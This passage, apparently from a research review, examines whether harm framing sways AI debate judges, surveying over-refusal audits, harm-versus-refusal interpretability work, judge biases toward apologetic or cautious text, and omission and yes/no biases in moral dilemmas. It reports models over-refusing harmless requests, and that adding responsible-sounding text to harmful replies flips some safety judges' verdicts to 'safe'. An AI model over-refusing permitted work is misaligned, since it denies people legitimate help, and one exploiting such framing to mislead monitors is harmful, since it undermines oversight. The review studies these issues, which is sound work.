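| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 1.56% | 11.70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 4.22% | 0.30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 9.78% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 3.78% | 0.46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.44% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26% | 0.67% | 4.36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 0.00% | 29.71% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 0.00% | 13.79% |

Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost uncorrelated with the rate of answering harmful ones (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B rarely did either, so a model can be safe without overreacting to wording. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that both behaviors are stable within a model family, but this fits Qwen better than Llama. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11% of harmless prompts, while Llama-3.3-70B refused less than 1%.

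Many of the mistaken refusals involved persuasion, political disagreement or sensitive social topics, which are common in debates. Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for "debatable content", although the user had said the site focused on freedom of speech. In a dataset about hate speech, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

None of the 21 models is among today's leading ones, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of those. If over-refusal reliably predicted how a model behaves as a judge, harm framing would sway some judges and barely affect others, and it would probably be becoming less effective.

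### Recognizing harm without refusing

A debate judge has no reason to refuse anything, so harm framing must influence it in some way other than triggering a refusal, such as by making one position seem harmful. Whether evidence about over-refusal applies here depends on whether a model represents "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" as the same thing.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent these two concepts separately. Researchers can locate a concept in a model by averaging the model's activations over prompts with some property and subtracting the average over prompts without it. The difference is called a direction, and adding it to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, shows what the direction does. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the last word of the user's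 instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting marks that follow the instruction.

Steering models along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made them refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

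The second result is weaker than it looks, as a reader of the researchers' summary pointed out. "No" is also a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might have produced it without the model judging harm at all. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may indeed just bring out words of refusal. The change to "Certainly" does not have this problem and is good evidence that models represent harm separately from refusal.

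Other work supports the separation between harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they differ most in the late layers. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) found separate sets of harm and refusal features in two open chat models. It also showed that the harm features causally affect the refusal features, so recognizing harm helps cause refusal.

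Zhao and colleagues report that a model refuses some requests even though it internally classes them as harmless. This suggests another explanation for the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts that Chen and colleagues saw in deep layers. Chen and colleagues looked at the last position in the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by what the model is about to do. The prompts may have looked alike there because the model was about to refuse both kinds, not because it had confused them.

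If so, over-refusal rates are a poor guide to how a model will judge. A model might refuse to kill a Python process even though it internally represents the request as harmless. Another might refuse almost nothing and yet react strongly when a debater calls a position deadly. Refusal rates might therefore not correlate with how much accusations sway models, even if the hypothesis were true. A more informative test would measure how far an accusation moves a judge's activations along the harmfulness direction, then check whether steering them back restores the original verdict.

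An experiment by Anthropic's interpretability team comes close to showing that a hint of harm can change a model's choice without making it refuse. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions that it answered correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129). The model usually answers such questions by directing attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw on earlier parts of a text, to the correct option. With the added statement, features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce that attention. Suppressing this one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

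The features involved in refusal can therefore distort a choice between two options even when the model does not decline to choose. This makes the separation between harm and refusal less reassuring, because a judge that never refuses may still be using those features. But the statement described what the user planned to do, which is a reason to withhold an answer, whereas an accusation in a debate describes the opponent's position. The statement also applied to the whole question, not to one of the two answers. Goel and colleagues present the result as preliminary.

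### From refusing to judging

Over-refusal extends to tasks in which the model only has to process someone else's words. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B refused to translate sensitive sentences or analyse their sentiment. One of their examples is a request for the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Sentiment analysis is a simple form of judging, since the model classifies a text without helping anyone act on it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes safety-tuned models that decline to translate toxic text, which keeps the text from reaching the classifier meant to detect it.

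Wuhrmann and colleagues found the same in more recent models. They took 100 disturbing passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, most of them about sexual offences, and asked five models to translate or summarize them. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the requests for summaries. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it added a content warning to 26.5% of its translations. Qwen3 32B did neither. Llama 3.3 70B refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German, although the passages described the same crimes.

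The warnings may be more relevant to judging than the refusals. A model that adds a warning does the task but also comments on the material, and Wuhrmann and colleagues worry that such comments could look like attempts to influence how court staff see a case. When they removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.3, its refusals fell from 6.8% to zero, but its warnings fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. So a model's reaction to disturbing content can largely remain even when it no longer refuses. However, adding a warning is different from reaching a verdict, and these passages were far more graphic than anything in a debate about a screening programme.

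In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model refused harmless prompts (r = 0.99), but much less on how often models gave harmful replies (r = 0.36). One put Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful replies at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that each judge applied its own safety standards to borderline replies. If they are right, safety training affects how a model judges other models' text, at least when the question is about harm, but a debate judge has to answer a different question.

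There is also evidence that trained caution can be limited to one kind of task. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 censors its answers to direct questions about sensitive political subjects. *R1dacted* (2025) had it summarize and translate 1,965 articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on these subjects and found no censorship. This is only an analogy, because political censorship may come from different training than harmlessness does. Still, it clearly shows that a model can react to a topic in its own answers but not when it processes other people's text.

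Maskey and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks, but the directions for over-refusal differed from task to task. The average over-refusal direction only partly overlapped with the general refusal direction (cosine similarity 0.41, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). If they are right, a model that over-refuses translation requests won't necessarily over-refuse when it judges a debate.

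But directions that look different can have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, such as safety, missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. The similarities between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. A similarity of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence that two habits are independent.

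Lindsey (2026) gives a broader reason for doubt in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If behaviour that developers want to spread stays narrow, we can't assume that an unwanted side effect will spread from refusing requests to judging debates. However, over-refusal is a failure of generalization too, in which a model trained to refuse requests about violence also refuses requests about killing Python processes. Training can generalize poorly by affecting too many situations or too few, and Lindsey's remark doesn't show which to expect from a judge.

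How well safety training generalizes probably depends on the kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a very different task, cut their own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

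In the harmlessness training of 2022, models learned from pairs of replies without being given reasons. That looks more like the narrow kind of training, so its effects may not have extended to judging. Training that teaches a model why harm matters is more likely to affect its verdicts, but it could make an accusation of harm either more or less effective. A judge that has learned to distinguish causing harm from talking about it should be harder to fool, while one that has learned mainly that avoiding harm comes first might give the win to whichever debater mentions harm.

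## Whether judges favour text that sounds safe

In tests by several researchers, model judges often preferred text that sounded cautious, apologetic or morally concerned, though the strength of the preference varied greatly between models. There is much less evidence that talk of danger makes a judge mark down a harmless text, which is what a debater who calls an opponent harmful wants.

### What an apology is worth

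In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 chat models which of two replies was safer. The 2,303 pairs of replies came from various models answering 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content.

In one test, the judge compared each reply with a copy that opened with an apology. The apology said that a chatbot could not respond to this, but the full reply still followed. In one example, that reply supplied tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The two texts were equally unsafe, and the judge could call a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the copy with the apology won minus the share that the original won, averaged over both orders of presentation.

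The other test is closer to ordinary use. The judge compared replies from two different models, then compared them again after the researchers added the apology to every reply from one model. The researchers then repeated the test with the apology added to the other model's replies instead. The score is the average change in win rate for the model whose replies included the apology.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in win rate between different models |
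|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | +13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 76% | +12 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | +6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | +12 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | +4 points |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40% | +5 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | +1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

A judge's preference between two copies of the same text is a poor measure of how much an apology sways it. In the equation for a verdict given earlier, the merits term is exactly zero for two copies, so any positive b, however small, makes a judge that runs without randomness pick the apologetic copy every time. When different replies compete, most pairs differ in merit by more than an apology can make up. If two models start level, GPT-4 Turbo's 15-point shift corresponds to a b of about 0.6, and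 the median judge's 6-point shift to about 0.24. The rhetorical tactics that earlier researchers tried on human judges had an effect of about 0.35, which is in the same range.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's explanation is that models usually apologise when they refuse an unsafe request, so apologies tend to appear in safe replies. A judge that has learned this correlation can rely on it without understanding safety. Checking how often the judge agrees with people, the usual test, would not expose the problem, because a judge that only looks for apologies will score well if most of the safe replies in a dataset contain one. The 11 judges agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time, and those that agreed more often were not reliably harder to sway.

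Command R is the exception, since it penalised the apology. But it penalised a fake citation almost exactly as much (−48% between copies and −8 points between models), so it may penalise any new opening sentence. Neither had much effect on Command R Plus, from the same developer. All 11 judges are chat models from 2024 or earlier, and none came in a version without safety training. The results therefore can't show that harmlessness training creates the preference for apologies, but they do show that a safety-trained chat model can lack it.

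Zhou and colleagues found a less consistent effect in somewhat newer judges. Besides testing the refusals described earlier, they added responsible-sounding text to 300 harmful replies, leaving the harmful part unchanged. The most effective addition changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. A different addition changed 12.3% of the correct verdicts from Llama Guard 4, a content moderation model. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another moderation model. Panels of judges and stricter grading prompts can reduce such effects.

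The additions that flipped the most correct verdicts made a new claim, for instance about the reply's purpose. Additions that only changed the tone had a much smaller effect, flipping 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% of the other language models'. So a careful tone swayed these judges only slightly.

How often judges were fooled also depended on the kind of content. The addition that most often fooled GPT-4o-mini did so on 13 of 28 replies containing disinformation and on none of the 17 about malware. Zhou and colleagues point out that judges were most reliable when the harmful content looked like code and least reliable when it was prose, where a framing sentence blends in more easily. Arguments about public policy are all prose, so judges may be less reliable on them too.

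### Refusals that win

The judges in these experiments had to assess safety, whereas a debate judge has to decide which side is right. It therefore matters whether judges also favour safe-sounding text when asked only which reply is better.

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used records from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply or a tie. Pasch kept the 49,938 comparisons with only one prompt and two replies, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies identified ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers, and was right about 88% of the time. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request may be harmful or wrong. In a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks some ability, such as access to current news. In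 a disclaimer, it raises a concern but answers anyway.

The last column of the table leaves out ties and gives the share of wins among the comparisons that had a winner.

| Type of reply | Who judged | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |
| Ethical refusal | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 32% |
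| Technical refusal | Users | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Technical refusal | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | 27% |
| Ethical disclaimer | Users | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Ethical disclaimer | GPT-4o | 46% | 46% | 8% | 50% |
| Ethical disclaimer | Llama 3 70B | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o judged them as when users did, though they still lost more often than they won. They lost about as often with either judge, so the extra wins came from fewer ties. Some increase in wins would have happened whatever the judges thought of refusals, because model judges call fewer ties in general (GPT-4o called ties on 9% of ordinary replies, and users on 31%).

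Leaving out ties removes most of that problem, and a large gap remains. Ethical refusals then win 14% of the time with users and 38% with GPT-4o, while technical refusals win 26% and 31%. Pasch's own analysis, which adjusts for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and what the rival reply did, found the models more lenient than users only towards ethical refusals. Refusing on ethical grounds lowered a reply's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3 70B. Refusing on technical grounds lowered it by 20 points with users, 20 with GPT-4o and 29 with Llama.

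Pasch calls this moderation bias, a tendency of model judges to rate ethical refusals more favourably than human users do. He deliberately takes no position on whether the judges are wrong, although the name suggests that they are. Part of the gap may come from users' irritation at being refused something harmful they had just asked for. Pasch expected the gap because developers train models to value this kind of caution, but he did not compare judges with and without such training and says that the cause remains open.

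The result for disclaimers is more relevant to debate than the result for refusals, because a debater argues for a position and may add moral concern, much as a disclaimer does. Ethical disclaimers won about half the time with users, GPT-4o and Llama. The two model judges therefore seem to have favoured refusals to answer, not ethical language as such, which makes moderation bias weaker support for the hypothesis than it first appears.

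Both of Pasch's judges are older models, and the pattern may have changed. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared newer judges with people and found that they still disagree about refusals. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred a reply from an OpenAI model and people did not, one reply fulfilled a harmful request and the other refused it. The paper's description suggests that GPT-5.1 preferred the reply that complied, which would be the reverse of moderation bias. But the measure can count differences in either direction, so the result doesn't support a firm conclusion.

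*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, helps to explain why judges differ. In it, 21 judges compared about 50,000 pairs of replies, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity, correctness and harmfulness. The study excluded two judges whose choices often depended on the order of the replies. When two of the remaining judges disagreed about which reply was better overall, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the correct final answer.

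Judges mostly detect the same harm but differ in how much weight they give it. Cao and colleagues estimated each judge's weight for each quality, using an equation like the one for debate verdicts. A given judge's weights stayed much the same when estimated from different halves of the data, but the correlation between two judges' weights averaged only about 0.61. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. A debater might easily sway such a judge by calling the opponent heartless, while another judge that detects the same lack of empathy might disregard it. The agreement figures somewhat overstate how often judges agree, because Cao and colleagues counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders.

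### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

Harm framing can damage an opponent only if talk of danger counts against a text that is not dangerous. The best available test uses the 300 refusals that Zhou and colleagues made to sound dangerous. None of the three additions changed more than 2.3% of a language model's correct verdicts. The direction of the changes also matters, because random changes in both directions would not help an accuser.

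Seven of the eight judges used language models (the other was the keyword filter), which makes 21 combinations of judge and addition. Verdicts shifted significantly in only one of the 21, towards "safe". When a refusal ended with a lecture on how dangerous such requests are, Qwen-Plus changed nine verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and none the other way. That may be because refusing models often lecture, so the lecture made the text sound even more like a refusal. The same lecture changed six of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to "unsafe" and none to "safe" under one of its two grading prompts, but this was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

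Some of the few changes to "unsafe" may have been correct. Two people checked 100 of the study's changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as errors. The other ten all involved supposed refusals that contained usable harmful material.

This is good evidence that the judges do not simply react to alarming words, but weaker evidence that b is small. A plain refusal is clearly safe, and the additive equation predicts that a small push will rarely overturn a clear verdict. Suppose a judge gives a refusal a 99% chance of being safe, which is a log-odds of 4.6. Alarming words with the illustrative b of 1.2 would lower that to 3.4, or 97%, and the verdict would still be "safe". The experiment could therefore have missed an effect large enough to decide a close debate. Testing replies that the judge is already unsure about would settle this.

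In the other half of the study, warnings of danger did move verdicts towards "unsafe". When a harmful reply ended with a warning that its contents were dangerous, Llama Guard 4 changed 16 verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe" and none the other way. A disclaimer at the start of harmful replies changed ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts from "safe" to "unsafe". These changes made the judges more accurate, because the replies were harmful. They suggest that describing a danger can help a judge notice harm it had missed, as a truthful harm claim in a debate should. The same description might also make a judge see harm in a borderline text that has none.

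*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) gives more reason for concern. It tested a judge on replies that agreed to help with a harmful request but then gave no help. The judge's instructions were to treat such replies as harmless, yet it gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, a refusal contradicted the alarming addition, while these replies contained only the agreement to help. A judge may rely on how a text sounds when it has little else to go on. That possibility is worrying for debate, which is meant for questions the judge cannot easily check.

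*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested seven judges that assess the safety of replies in Chinese. Some judges relied on the form of the request or the user's apparent intent instead of the content of the reply, so the user's words seem to have counted against some harmless replies. The median judge flagged 42% of safe replies as unsafe when the request involved joining pieces of text together, and 32% when it involved inserting or deleting text.

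These false alarms are relevant to the premise that a judge will hold an accusation against the position it describes, because the suspicious wording was in the request, not the reply. But a strange request is evidence that the user has bad intentions, whereas a debater has an obvious interest in accusing an opponent. A good judge should discount the accusation for that reason. The judges here were also asked only to catch unsafe replies, and it is hard to tell whether the request made the reply look unsafe or the judge lost track of what the reassembled text said.

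### Moral grandstanding

The experiments on apologies, refusals and alarming additions each tested a bias that the researchers had thought of beforehand. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for biases instead, and one that their program reported is called "moral grandstanding". The program works in rounds:

1. It starts with a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for long answers, and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. A large "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites the worse answer to appeal to a bias picked at random from the list. The teacher has to leave the final answer unchanged.
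2. The judge under test compares each pair and explains its choice. Where it picks the worse answer, the program asks it to explain the choice again in more depth, which tends to bring out further errors.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias that it thinks caused each mistake, and merges names that mean much the same.
4. The teacher then rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, to fit each new bias. If the judge makes more errors on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the bias counts as valid and joins the list for the next round.

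After up to four rounds, the program had found between 14 and 48 valid biases in each of seven small open models. The appendices list moral grandstanding as a bias of two judges, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Mistral-7B. The Mistral result comes from a separate single-round run that started from a list of social biases such as gender stereotypes. They define the bias for Qwen as using public discourse to raise one's moral status, often through exaggerated or overly emotional responses, and for Mistral as using moral talk for self-promotion, often at the expense of practical advice.

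Lai and colleagues describe the Qwen list as examples of valid biases and the Mistral biases as "effective", which implies that moral grandstanding passed the test in step 4, but they give no error rate for it on either judge. They break down results by bias only for Qwen3-8B, and moral grandstanding is not among the biases they found in that model.

The results for Qwen3-8B also show that the test was easy to pass. One bias that counted as valid for it was "moral licensing", which roughly means letting ethical caveats excuse a harmful answer. Rewriting answers to fit this bias raised the judge's error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three pairs out of 620. The error rate on the unchanged pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round. So a bias could count as valid without having a measurable effect, and there is no way to tell whether moral grandstanding had one.

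The two judges were also inaccurate. Qwen2.5-1.5B was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than chance, and Mistral-7B on 43.9%. The names of the biases are the teacher's interpretation of the judge's explanations for its own mistakes, and those explanations may not reflect what influenced its judgment. Some of the names are far-fetched. For example, Mistral's list includes speciesism because of how the judge reasoned about a pufferfish's fitness for public office.

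Two other entries are closer to the hypothesis. Both judges' lists contain a "moral bias", which for Mistral includes dismissing accurate information because it conflicts with a moral standard. Qwen2.5-1.5B also brought real-world safety concerns into a puzzle about collisions between infinitely sturdy cars, which is much the same mistake as choosing the answer to a factual question by its effect on burglars. But several judges showed the opposite tendency, preferring detailed, actionable instructions to a more cautious answer even when the instructions could be dangerous. For Qwen3-8B, this "action bias" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 40.5%, a much larger increase than moral licensing produced.

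Biases found in small models might also affect large ones. Lai and colleagues used ten biases from Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder version of JudgeBench. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 36.7% on the original to 74.7% on the new version, while Doubao-Seed-1.6's rose only from 11.9% to 20.4%. These rates overstate how often such rewrites work, because the researchers kept only pairs that had already fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, in both orders. The rates also combine all ten biases, so they don't show the effect of moral grandstanding in particular.

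### Credit for caution and the penalty for being accused

A debater who calls the other side's plan deadly could benefit in two ways. The judge might give the accuser credit for sounding concerned about patients, or it might think worse of the plan because of what the accuser said about it. The b in the equation combines them:

b = credit for the accuser's own tone + penalty for the accused position

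Most of the evidence is about whether judges reward text for sounding safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put the apology in the text that benefited from it, Pasch's refusals contained no criticism of other responses, and Lai and colleagues had the teacher change the tone of the wrong answer without attacking the right one. Zhou and colleagues also made harmful replies sound responsible. Their refusals that sounded dangerous come closest to testing whether judges penalise text for seeming harmful, but the alarming words were part of the refusals, and no other party made an accusation. None of these studies had one party call a rival's text harmful and then had a judge choose between them.

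Credit for caution might not help an accuser, because apologies and refusals are restrained and polite, while an accusation is an attack. Anthropic reworded some of its principles in 2022 because training had made its assistant too harsh, so a judge trained that way may penalise a debater who calls the opponent's plan monstrous. The credit term would then be negative for accusations, and the judge that most favours apologies could be the hardest to persuade with an accusation. Until someone tests this directly, a judge's score on the apology tests should not count as a prediction of how it will respond to harm framing.

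The difference also affects how much damage the tactic could do. In the earlier example, where A had the weaker case and b was 1.2, making an accusation raised A's win rate from 27% to 55%. If all of the 1.2 is credit for sounding concerned, B can earn the same credit by expressing concern for patients too, and A falls back to 27%. If all of it is a penalty on B's position, expressing concern doesn't help B, and A still wins 55% unless B makes an equally damaging countercharge. So a judge that only gives credit would reward both debaters for padding their speeches with moral concern, which is wasteful but fairly harmless, while a judge that penalizes accused positions would keep favouring the policy that sounds kinder.

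A small addition to the direct experiment would separate the penalty against the plan from the credit a debater earns for accusing it. An outsider could make the accusation that the plan would let innocent patients die, in a comment placed between the speeches. Neither debater could then earn credit for it, so any remaining shift against the plan would be the penalty. The experiment would also need a version with a neutral comment from the same outsider, because Lukassen and colleagues found that almost any added note changes some verdicts.

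## How language models decide moral questions

A judge may lean towards one side of a moral question before either debater has spoken. If safety-trained models generally preferred the side that warns of harm, debaters who call their opponents harmful would win more often even if the accusation itself had no effect on the judge. Experiments on moral dilemmas show that many models do lean one way, but mostly towards leaving things as they are, which only sometimes helps a debater who warns of harm.

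### A preference for doing nothing

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the moral choices of language models with those of people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's four experiments. In the first, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. They also responded to nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought.

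Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. People have this bias too, but the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people. They did so whether or not the action broke a moral rule, which suggests they were not only avoiding wrongdoing.

The group problems produced an even larger gap. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. Keeping a screening programme sounds kind and requires no change, so an AI judge with this bias might strongly favour it before reading any argument.

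The models also tended to answer "no" whichever way the question was framed. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the resulting gap averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Another experiment, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, found both biases in the models again.

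The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the cause of the biases. The raw pretrained model had neither bias, and the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. So fine-tuning does not always create these biases, and the training data seems to matter. Maier attributes the biases to training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

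Among studies of moral judgment, this comes closest to the before-and-after comparison needed for the first premise of the hypothesis. But like the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, it can't separate the effects of harmlessness training from those of the rest of chatbot training, and it covered only one model family.

### Inaction or the word "no"?

Because most questions ask whether to do something, a preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a habit of saying "no". In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (October 2026) tried to measure the preference for inaction more carefully by asking about each dilemma in two ways.

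In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanize it. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend euthanize the deer. In the second, the friend is about to euthanize it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that favours euthanasia should answer "yes" and then "no", and a model that opposes it should answer the reverse. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the model chose not to intervene both times even though the outcomes are opposite. They count two "yes" answers as action bias.

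The benchmark has 218 such pairs. To find hard dilemmas, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer each one from the standpoint of five moral philosophies and kept those where at least two philosophies consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then tested 13 other models without assigning them a philosophy.

The table gives the results for 11 of them. A consistent pair contains one answer for action and one for inaction, so the share of all answers that favour inaction is (1 + omission bias rate − action bias rate) / 2. This share would be 50% for a model that favours neither.

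| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Share of answers favouring inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 63% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25% | 2% | 61% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22% | 2% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 0.5% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 15% | 49% |
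| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 42% |

Most of the models leaned towards inaction, but GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 had almost no leaning and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. The GPT-4o result is surprising because Cheung and colleagues found a strong omission bias in four models, including GPT-4o. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts, which seem to matter a great deal.

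The bias was also much weaker on ordinary dilemmas. On average, the eight models in the main experiment chose inaction both times in 30% of the selected pairs, but in only 17% of a random sample from the full pool. Debate is meant for contested questions, so the 30% figure may be more relevant.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models favour inaction more when a dilemma describes more harm. The omission bias rate was only about 2 to 5 points higher in the 218 dilemmas with the most kinds of harm or rule-breaking than in a random sample. It was 9 to 12 points higher in dilemmas selected for philosophical disagreement. So the models favoured inaction mainly when a question was contested, and the amount of harm described made little difference. This is mild evidence against the hypothesis, though none of the descriptions was an accusation by an opponent.

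The study is seriously limited because inaction means "no" in both versions of every dilemma. A model that tends to say "no" but has no moral preference for inaction would get the same score as one with real omission bias. A third question would distinguish the two models. If the friend is about to euthanize the deer and the question is "Will you let your friend go ahead?", a model that prefers inaction should say "yes", while one that tends to say "no" will say "no".

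There is good evidence that some language models are biased towards answering "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks, but found that models favoured "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that switching between neutral labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", also altered models' moral judgments, and they reject the conclusions of earlier work that had overlooked this.

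### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these effects. Huang gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten fairly recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and collected 1.35 million responses. In some prompts he asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and in others whether the model opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

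If the model says "no" to both, there are at least three possible reasons. It may favor the word "no", favor the last option, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these explanations by swapping the order of the options and by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". The word accounted for 70 of those points and the order for the other 21. With neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no", the model had no clear tendency to affirm or reject the proposal. The size of the effect is uncertain because many of the planned answers were unusable. Still, a researcher who asked only yes-or-no questions could easily have mistaken the model for a very cautious one.

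GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. With reasoning off, its yes-or-no answers looked consistent, with a gap of 8 points that could have been chance. With A and B as labels, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 42 points, so it often agreed both when asked whether it approved of something and when asked whether it opposed it. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with a gap of 26 points. A habit of rejecting things is therefore not a general feature of safety-trained models.

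Huang's results also explain why contested questions bring out such biases. For each model, Huang fitted

log-odds of choosing a course = (θ ± m) / s

Here θ is how much the model favours the course when it rates the options on a scale, m is the pull of the question's form, and s is small if the model is decisive. The equation has the same form as the one for a debate verdict, with θ/s in place of the merits and m/s in place of b. For Gemini 3 Flash, the pull of the word "no" was 1.2, the same as b in the screening example. If nothing else favoured either answer, the model would choose a course 23% of the time when that meant saying "yes" and 77% when it meant saying "no". The pull made almost no difference where a model already had a firm view.

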